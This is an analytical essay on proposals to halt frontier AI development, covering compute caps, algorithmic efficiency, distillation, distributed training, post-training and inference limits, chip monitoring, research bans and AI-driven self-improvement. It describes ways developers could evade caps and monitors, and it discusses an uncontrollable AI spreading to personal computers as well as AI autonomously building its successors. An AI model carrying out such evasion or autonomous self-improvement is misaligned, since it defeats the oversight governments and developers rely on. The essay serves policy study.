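The rate of three comes from Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an Epoch AI study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Two other estimates are close. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three from the fall in open models' prices, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Amodei guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

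Anson Ho has since become much less sure. In a later article for Epoch AI, he found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He conceded that one of his papers had falsely assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any moment. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that this error could have biased the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now a factor of ten a year, counting post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty. The sixfold rate in the worked example is only an illustration. It is twice Ho's original figure and falls between Amodei's guess and Ho's new one.

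The extreme estimates are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A reader of the full post on LessWrong thought that the high figures overstated real progress, but that threefold was too low.

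Gundlach and MIRI measure different things. Holding data fixed is the right way to measure how good the algorithms are. But a developer under a compute cap can also use better data, distillation and post-training, so the broader measure matters more here, even if companies inflate it by tuning their models to benchmarks.

| Efficiency gain per year | What it describes | Years after GPT-4 until a 10^24 run matches it | Years until a cap that starts at 10^24 must fall to 10^22 |
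|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Fixed data and model size | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Illustration | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | All training, Ho's best guess | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI's one-year forecast, if it persisted | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All these rates come from a period in which companies were building ever larger models, and a cap might lower them. Some improvements help more in bigger runs. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from gains that increase with scale, some of it would stop when runs stopped growing. Ho finds this plausible but thinly supported, since the experiments ended at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated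 to 10^23. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Lowering the cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. It would reach 10^22, the bottom of MIRI's monitored band, after just over four years.

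Lowering the cap eventually makes it hard to enforce. MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and calculates that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Once the cap has fallen to that level, people could break it on machines that no inspector visits. MIRI's researchers note that the size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink threefold each year. Starting from 16, it would drop below a single H100 in two and a half years, and an H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. PauseAI worries that training a superintelligence might one day cost a few thousand dollars. Both groups therefore also want to restrict research, so that the cap can fall more slowly.

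Someone also has to decide on each cut to the cap. Miotti wanted the member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which his draft calls an imperfect proxy. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel guided by capability tests, though they leave open which tests to use. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, and it would keep a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

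Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, approves it. MIRI's researchers see this need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. But it also means that if China wants a lower cap and the United States doesn't, the old cap stands, and each year that cap permits a stronger model. If the cap instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop the cut, the country that wanted a looser cap would have to persuade the other. None of the three proposals includes an automatic cut.

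PauseAI's third test covers any training run whose developers expect the model to beat GPT-4, however small the run, so no threshold has to be lowered as algorithms improve. But somebody has to predict the model's performance, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She thinks fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's lawmakers, adds that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need vastly different amounts of compute, and that the total doesn't show how many people will use a model or for what. It recommends using compute only as a cheap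 first filter to pick out developers who deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise accepts thresholds for screening models but not for governing them afterwards.

If a compute threshold only triggers extra checks, a developer whose harmless model is flagged loses some time. Under a ban, no further checks follow, so the same mistake stops a useful project, while a dangerous model just under the threshold goes ahead. The critics' evidence therefore counts for more against a ban than against the reporting rules they mostly had in mind.

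Proponents know that compute is a rough proxy but argue that the alternatives are worse. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that the testers thought of, and that using compute lets regulators act before those abilities appear. MIRI's low cap, exemptions and monitored band all help compensate for a poor measure. The low cap reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, and the exemptions reduce the burden on harmless ones. Accepting a rough proxy is reasonable if one dangerous model could kill everyone, but there is less reason to accept it if the harms would be smaller and people could notice and correct them.

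A more specific problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. A cap on new runs leaves existing large models available, so a developer could distil one without coming near 10^24 FLOP.

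MIRI's rules for the monitored band would partly address distillation. Inspectors would see the training data, and the approved list covers ways of generating data as well as algorithms, so the technical body could refuse runs that relied on a stronger model's outputs. Inspectors would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP. Distillation also mainly brings a student model close to its teacher's level rather than past it, so a cap that prevents stronger teachers should limit how capable students can become.

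The third way around the cap is to spread a run over many small sites. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such clusters, for about $50 million, could do it in a week if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. In practice they would lose a good deal, because chips in different places exchange data slowly, but companies and small research groups keep publishing better methods for training this way. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to share a job, so the run would be illegal, but it would be hard to detect.

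Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and lowering the permitted cluster size if that isn't enough. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though he admits that a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for it directly. MIRI would also restrict research on distributed training.

According to Barnett, limits on training compute work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition, inference scaling threatens the second, and better algorithms threaten both. Barnett thinks, however, that dangerous amounts of inference might also need clusters large enough for inspectors to watch. A new method of building AI that needed far less compute could break both conditions,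 and MIRI's researchers say their agreement would not withstand it.

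## Post-training, inference and deployment

A limit on pre-training works well only if models get most of their ability from pre-training. That was roughly true in March 2023. Since late 2024, companies have made their models much more capable in two other ways, both of which they can apply to a base model (the product of pre-training) they already have.

One way to improve a model after pre-training is more reinforcement learning, now on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The other is inference scaling, mostly by letting the model write out far more of its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

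### How much the later stages add

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the gains in its models came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If this is right, a ban on new pre-training runs that began the day GPT-4o came out would not have stopped any of these models.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 1.5 model from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 but scaled up the reinforcement learning by a factor of 20, according to company figures reported by Digital Applied (2026). Post-training used more computation than pre-training, so an inspector who counted only the pre-training run would have missed more than half of the total.

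In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of inference. Reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models. It taught them to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and Ord found that the longer chains contributed much more of the improvement. The company pays for the extra length with every answer.

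Ord also estimated an exchange rate between the two. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives his figure: reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times as much computation to deliver what 100 times as much inference does. Since 10,000 is the square of 100, the relation for smaller steps, if it holds there, is

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference)²

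If a treaty limited a developer's reinforcement learning to a tenth of what the developer wanted, the developer could make up the loss by using √10, or about 3.2, times as much computation on each answer. A limit of a hundredth would require ten times as much. On these figures, a government that limited post-training but not inference would restrict the less efficient of the two ways to improve performance.

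Epoch AI considers the data on reinforcement learning too thin to support much extrapolation. It also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. This makes inference harder to contain, because a level of ability that only a large company can afford to run this year may soon be cheap. But Ord himself found that in the first reasoning models, long chains of thought helped only after some reinforcement learning, so a cap low enough to prevent that initial training would still have mattered.

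### MIRI's list of what to halt

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argued in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments may need separate capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference. Limits on training may be enough before anyone has built a dangerous model. Once one exists, those limits do little about it, and the government has to control who runs it and for what.

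The three researchers, all at MIRI, listed 35 measures in six groups and graded how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. For each group, the table gives an example of each grade.

| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Periodic inspections of data centres | Moving chips into a few registered sites | Chips that report their own location |
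| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories | Controlling equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain governance hardware |
| Monitoring of computation | Compute thresholds | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring home computers |
| Other monitoring | Outside evaluation of models | Auditors inside companies | AI systems as auditors |
| Limiting the spread of models | Restricting the release of weights | Securing weights against theft | Models that nobody can fine-tune |
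| Research | Instructing models not to speed up AI research | Banning particular lines of research | (none) |

The grades don't cover politics. Restricting the release of weights is graded "high" because it needs only a rule and someone to enforce it. Most of the controls a government would want after a release are graded "low", since nobody has working technology to stop people from fine-tuning the published model or running it at home.

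Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI system that people cannot control would be relatively simple if it were running in a data centre, but they do not know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into options such as switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. People calling for a halt would not want to depend on these options, which is a strong reason to act before a dangerous model exists, or at least before its developer publishes it.

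### The 2023 letter and PauseAI

It is unclear whether the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted would have covered post-training, because its letter referred to "more powerful" models than GPT-4 and its FAQ to "larger" ones. Reinforcement learning would have made GPT-4 more powerful but not larger, since post-training changes a model's weights without adding any. Under the FAQ's wording, laboratories could have spent the six months training GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o.

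Inference lay outside the pause on either reading. This was a reasonable choice in 2023, but it would be harder to defend now.

PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments as well as training runs. A developer could deploy a model only after independent testers had established that it had no dangerous capabilities, and the agency could add to the list of dangerous capabilities as AI improved. New training runs would need approval if the model was above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which a model counts as "more powerful than GPT-4".

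PauseAI sets no separate limit on post-training, but two of its rules might cover it. Fine-tuning a model with more than a billion parameters could count as a new training run, and the agency would then have to approve an enormous number of small projects. PauseAI would also forbid any training that developers or regulators expect to take a general model past GPT-4, unless they can guarantee its safety. Reinforcement learning can take an existing model past that level, so this rule covers the newer methods better than a size limit would.

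Neither rule limits how much computation a model may use per answer. This weakens the approval of deployments, because testers examine a model with a particular amount. If a customer later uses 30 times as much, the model may do things the testers never saw. The agency could fix this by approving a model only up to a stated amount of inference, or by testing it with far more than any customer could afford. PauseAI accepts that relying entirely on such evaluations "is not enough", but doesn't mention this weakness.

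The bill from Sanders and Casar would freeze fine-tuning as well as release.

### A separate cap on post-training

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its general cap on training. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. As with other training, runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

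MIRI's researchers wrote this rule for large models that already existed. Many of those have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but may be able to stop people from substantially improving them.

Ord's figure of 1 per cent gives a rough idea of what the cap would prevent. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so reinforcement learning on a base model of that size would take 2 × 10^23, twice what MIRI allows. For DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24, it would take 3 × 10^22, so the developer could turn it into a reasoning model if the inspectors approved and the methods were on the permitted list. The cap is stricter on larger models, as it should be, but it loosens as post-training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap would within eight months achieve as much as a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would today.

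The draft caps each run, but its definitions do not settle whether successive runs on the same model are added together. A developer could therefore ask to do several runs of just under 10^23. The inspectors could refuse, but it would be simpler to apply the cap to all the post-training a model had received since the agreement began.

Small groups would be harder to stop. MIRI calculates that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half of peak speed, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days and the general cap in two years. Epoch AI assumes only 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed for reinforcement learning, which would stretch the 73 days to between six months and two years. A patient group with a downloaded model could still reach 10^23 FLOP at that speed.

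### Running old models on existing chips

The same draft puts no cap on inference. Companies could keep offering the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that existed when the agreement began. Owners would also keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors on site, but the owner of a smaller cluster above the limit might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely.

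This differs sharply from the 2023 demand by Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to shut down all the large GPU clusters. MIRI's researchers considered destroying the chips. A country that decided to break the agreement would then have to make chips before it could build a superintelligence, which would lengthen what they call the breakout time. They decided that this was not clearly worth losing every useful service that runs on AI chips, since they thought governments could track the chips and check their use.

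That check has to distinguish inference from training. Scher (2025) explained one method in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft. In a large training run, groups of perhaps 64 chips each process different data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. These exchanges require enormous traffic between groups. When the same chips answer customers' questions, each group can work almost independently. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would leave the chips able to serve customers but far too slow for training.

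Another method is to have the owner declare what the chips have been doing and let inspectors repeat a sample of the work elsewhere. Under the draft, if no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of it is inference. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the developer rewards the good ones. Each group of chips can generate attempts with little communication between groups, so slow connections would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than they hinder pre-training. Rerunning a sample of the work should still reveal the training, but only if the sample includes the steps that change the weights.

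Even perfect monitoring of this kind would show only whether anyone was training a model, not whether someone was using an existing model for forbidden research. Scher said that allowing inference suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to draw the line elsewhere, then find out who was running which models and whether anyone was using them for AI development, which he called a much harder problem.

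MIRI's researchers thought in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Going by Anthropic's account of its own coding agents, that view already seems out of date. MIRI also acknowledged that inference scaling was an early sign that progress might depend less on large training runs, and warned that waiting could make the agreement inadequate. The draft allows for some of this by having its technical body watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better, and adjust the limits if necessary.

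### Inside the company and outside it

In the week of the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, as the Future of Life Institute mentioned in its FAQ. If the commission had agreed, OpenAI could not have sold GPT-5, but it could have trained the model, given it to all its engineers and used it to help develop GPT-6.

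A demand to stop only the release of a model can be monitored without inspectors, because releases are public. Stopping release would also keep outsiders from misusing the model, and so would address much of the worry about fraud, propaganda or terrorists using AI.

A ban on releasing models to customers does much less for people who fear that companies will lose control of AI. A company's staff get a model first, and they are the people most likely to have it work on its own successor. An unreleased model may also be more dangerous to keep than it looks, because someone could steal the weights.

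PauseAI does not define "deployment", so it is unclear whether its proposed agency would have a say over internal use. If deployment means only release, a company could use an untested model internally for as long as it liked. If it includes internal use, the agency would have to approve a model before engineers could put it to work, and would presumably need to let them run it for testing first. Amodei's suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days explicitly covers internal use, but would only delay it.

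Checking internal use requires someone inside the company. Barnett and colleagues propose resident auditors, like the compliance monitors that some financial firms must accept, along with whistleblower protection and compulsory reports on what models can do. They also suggest that developers train their models to refuse to speed up AI research. This would at least make internal misuse more awkward, but developers could remove the restriction.

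### A finished model on the day of the stop

The table shows what a company could do under five of the proposals if a stop began just after it finished a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times GPT-4's total. In this example, the company has completed post-training and its engineers have started using the model, but it has not released the model to customers.

| Proposal | Let staff use it | Sell access | Publish the weights | Train it further |
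|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Only on small clusters | Only on small clusters | Not addressed | Not in a large run |
| Miotti, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| PauseAI | Unclear | With approval | With approval | Only if safety is guaranteed |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Yes | Yes, on monitored chips | Not addressed | Up to 10^23 FLOP a run |

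The 2023 letter would restrict the company least. It never asked anyone to stop releasing or using models, so the company could release this one even though the FAQ's exemption for existing products does not cover a model that is not yet on sale. Further training is less certain. Both versions of the request seem to forbid it, because the model is already larger and more powerful than GPT-4. But the FAQ also described the pause as concerning only "frontier runs", and the company could argue that a little fine-tuning does not count as one.

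Yudkowsky's shutdown would take away a company's large GPU clusters but leave it with the model's weights. The company could no longer serve millions of customers, but a small team could still run the model on a few GPUs. Only Miotti's treaty would make the company give up the model, because it forbids possession of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Under MIRI's draft, the company keeps both the model and the right to sell it. None of the fifteen articles covers publishing weights, so the company could apparently publish them too, and nobody could reverse that. The technical body may require tests of models that developers train under the agreement's rules, but this model predates the rules, so the company could apparently avoid the tests by never training it again. The simplest fix would be to require tests of every large unreleased model when the agreement begins, and to forbid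 publishing any that had not passed.

A company halfway through pre-training would be much worse off. If its partial model counts as one that already exists, the company can add at most 10^23 FLOP. If it doesn't, the rest of the run falls under the general cap, which it has probably passed already. Either way the run would end, while a competitor that finished a week earlier could keep and sell its model. Every laboratory would therefore have a reason to hurry while governments negotiated. Miotti's ban on possession would remove that reason, but it would also take away models that customers already use.

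## Limits on research and hardware

A company that obeyed limits on training, inference and release could still pay people to look for better ways of building AI. The 2023 letter did not restrict that work, but MIRI and PauseAI think a long stop would have to. MIRI would ban parts of machine learning research outright, PauseAI would have governments consider limits on what researchers publish, and both would slow the improvement of chips.

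The idea of restricting research dates back at least to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called "relinquishment" the only realistic answer to some technologies, in an essay that the legal blog Verfassungsblog recalls. MIRI's researchers call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but say they propose them because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

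### Why a compute cap needs help

Better algorithms let developers train more capable AI under the same compute cap each year. If governments kept lowering the cap to compensate, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The yearly gain is an average, and some progress comes in sudden jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step. Steady progress would give the treaty's technical body some warning, but another advance like the Transformer might not. Someone might also succeed with a different kind of AI, perhaps one modelled more closely on the brain, that needs far fewer chips than today's methods and so would hardly be affected by a limit on training compute.

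A compute cap alone might slow research, since researchers test their ideas by training models. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computation each took to develop. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to the number of operations OpenAI used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Half would also have been possible on eight or fewer H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of 16 unmonitored.

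A cap would have blocked the other half, and counting innovations doesn't show which half mattered more. Barnett also found that the compute required for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year, so a cap may slow research more in future than it would have before. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that some advances don't depend on compute and that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models.

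In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a cap as low as MIRI's. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would be about three and a half years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. But his point is hard to dispute for a halt lasting decades.

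### What MIRI would restrict

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for getting round the compute thresholds
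- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort this research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, and prevent Banned Research. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish Banned Research, or supply chips for it. MIRI listed so many activities because a company in one country might hire somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each government could then claim that the research was happening elsewhere.

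The division could redraw the line between the classes as AI changes, and researchers could ask it to. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also move the line immediately, under the same thirty-day power that applies to the compute cap. A student's project might therefore be banned partway through.

Researchers could still build AI for particular purposes. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. MIRI hopes that fields outside AI would barely notice the restrictions.

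Within AI, the scope is less clear. Article VIII covers "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" cuts in computation, which would exclude most machine learning papers, since most report small gains. But in their notes on the article, MIRI's researchers write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. This broader scope fits the article's purpose better, because many small gains add up to the yearly improvement that MIRI fears, but it would also ban much of what machine learning researchers do.

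The chip rules, by contrast, are meant to keep AI hardware easy to monitor. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Simpler ways of making chips would undermine chip tracking, which relies on there being only a few factories. Companies could keep making existing designs, but the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips they made each year. The cap would leave enough to replace old chips and expand a little, but would stop any country from building up a stockpile and then leaving the agreement. MIRI considered banning all new AI chips but thought they were too useful.

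### PauseAI's version

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal lists limits on research under "long term policy", separately from the treaty PauseAI wants now. It says governments should consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms and of "runtime" improvements that get more out of existing models. It also says they should consider limiting advances in chips, including lithography (printing circuits onto silicon), chip design, and newer approaches such as photonic and quantum computing.

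PauseAI's limit would restrict publishing methods but, unlike MIRI's draft, would still let people develop them. A company could invent a better algorithm, keep it secret and use it in any training run that PauseAI's other rules allowed. Large companies already keep much of their work secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But PauseAI aims the limit at people who might train a superintelligence on a tiny budget, and they probably depend on published methods.

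PauseAI suggests enforcing the limit in the same way as bans on illegal pornography. The comparison doesn't work very well, because a moderator can recognise illegal pornography by looking at it, but even an expert may not know which algorithm matters until somebody has tried it on a large scale. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, presented it as a better way to translate between languages.

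### Finding people who break the ban

Algorithm research is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity, because it can be done with a laptop and a few rented chips. MIRI's plan for catching people who do it relies on only a few of them being able to make much difference. Its researchers added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and estimated that the top companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. The people critical to frontier AI probably number in the hundreds. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model.

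Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it, and would track where they work. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. Each government would set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. MIRI also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

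Inspectors could also catch banned research when somebody used it. A monitored training run that relied on a method missing from the approved list would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. This check would miss small runs, and MIRI worries about methods that make small runs more powerful.

Limits on research would have to cover many more people outside the big companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and MIRI estimates that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Its researchers concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI unnoticed, but argue that most AI researchers want to obey the law and have a job, so cutting off funding and publication would stop much of the research. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without being noticed,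 though researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

A research ban that some people evaded would still be useful alongside a compute cap. If it halved the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement, measured on the logarithmic scale researchers use for compute, governments would have twice as long before they had to lower the cap to any given level. Slowing progress would not be enough for MIRI's purposes if a single breakthrough could make a home computer dangerous.

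### Would the ban stop safety research too?

A ban on capability research would also block some safety research, because the two overlap. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would make the model easier to control. It would also make the model more capable, because the model could finish longer tasks without going off track.

Article VIII of MIRI's draft has no exemption for safety research. The draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but evaluations are only part of safety research. Little safety research would count as work on a specific application, since the models that worry people are general ones.

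The Research Controls division could class such work as Controlled and let it continue under supervision. But the researcher could not try the new method in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had approved it. If the halt lasts decades, as MIRI thinks it may have to, a wait of a few months would matter little. In a pause of a year or two, the same wait could use up much of the time the pause was supposed to provide. A standing exemption for safety research would shorten the wait, but it would give every laboratory a reason to describe its work as safety research.

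### Free speech and the precedents

Restricting what researchers publish raises a constitutional problem, at least in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines possible legal challenges to a scheme for classifying AI research, including challenges based on the First Amendment's protection of speech. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully.

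MIRI cites as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain facts about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovered them. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

Another of MIRI's precedents is American control of encryption, which the government long regulated as a munition. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review written for a research fellowship in 2025, describes how two academics published the principle of public-key encryption in 1976, a programmer later released a free encryption program on the internet, and protesters printed algorithms on T-shirts. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code was speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a student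 who wanted to publish his own encryption program. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. A contributor to *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on LessWrong, said that the rules made exporting strong encryption illegal for a while but didn't prevent it.

*Restricting dangerous research* argues that secrecy worked better for nuclear weapons than it would for AI, for three reasons. A single design could save a rival years of experiments, censors could recognise dangerous facts such as the critical mass of plutonium, and nobody could build a bomb without rare materials and factories that were hard to hide. AI researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them, and the same algorithm can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. The paper also argues that AI's physical needs are easier to meet because anyone can rent chips. That is true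 of small experiments, but frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place, which is why MIRI relies on controlling chips as well as ideas.

Biologists have sometimes stopped research by choice. They paused recombinant DNA work before the Asilomar conference, though Soviet scientists carried on. In January 2012, researchers studying how the H5N1 flu virus might spread among mammals began a 60-day pause that ended up lasting about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funds from some research that made viruses more dangerous. Withholding government funds would do less in AI, where private companies pay for most of the leading work.

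The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret programme for two decades, with tens of thousands of staff. This counts against MIRI's expectation that intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project. But the convention had no inspectors, and MIRI's draft agreement would have many. MIRI claims only that the precedents show such rules are feasible, not that the rules would work.

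MIRI's researchers accept that tracking AI researchers could invite authoritarian abuse, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control shared between countries to guard against it. But they think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument depends on superintelligence being near, so someone who expects it in fifty years has less reason to accept interviews with scientists now.

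### Stopping AI from doing the research

A narrower demand would let human researchers continue their work but forbid AI systems to take it over. The demand stems from a fear of recursive self-improvement. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, which limits the term to AI that builds its successor with full autonomy.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought says that perhaps a few dozen people produce the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI could match them might run thousands or millions of copies of it. Interviews with AI researchers suggested that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson thinks developers should go most slowly during this period.

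The 2025 proposals mostly treated automated research as one danger among several. *Restricting dangerous research* recommends stricter rules for work on self-improvement than for work on, for example, recommendation systems. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could inspect training data to check that nobody was training a model to automate AI research. By September 2026, limiting automated research had become a separate demand. Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its 2023 letter, called for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. OpenAI said that month that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026).

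A ban on using AI to do AI research would avoid most of the free speech problem, because it would restrict what companies run on their computers and leave people free to think, teach and publish. It would also give inspectors fewer places to look, because running a million artificial researchers takes a great many chips. But human researchers would go on improving algorithms at their present pace, so a compute cap would still become less effective over time, and the ban would only keep that from speeding up.

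The word "autonomous" is harder to define. According to Common Dreams' *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in January 2026 that the process had begun there. Yet both companies said publicly in 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, also says that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, although several laboratories say AI writes most of their new code.

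Bengio's ban would therefore not forbid anything companies are known to be doing. A company could comply by having an employee quickly approve each of the AI's plans. To prevent this, a rule would need to be based on something measurable, such as the share of computing power used for AI-directed experiments. Sarma and colleagues found that laboratories don't systematically report such figures, so compulsory reporting would have to come first.

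Some scientists think the danger is imaginary. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself was "nonsense", because it would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself in the real world. In a 2026 experiment, an AI system improved another model only modestly over four rounds of training. If Bentley is right, a ban on full autonomy would disrupt almost nothing. Banning AI assistance in general would be very disruptive, since programmers at these companies use it every day.

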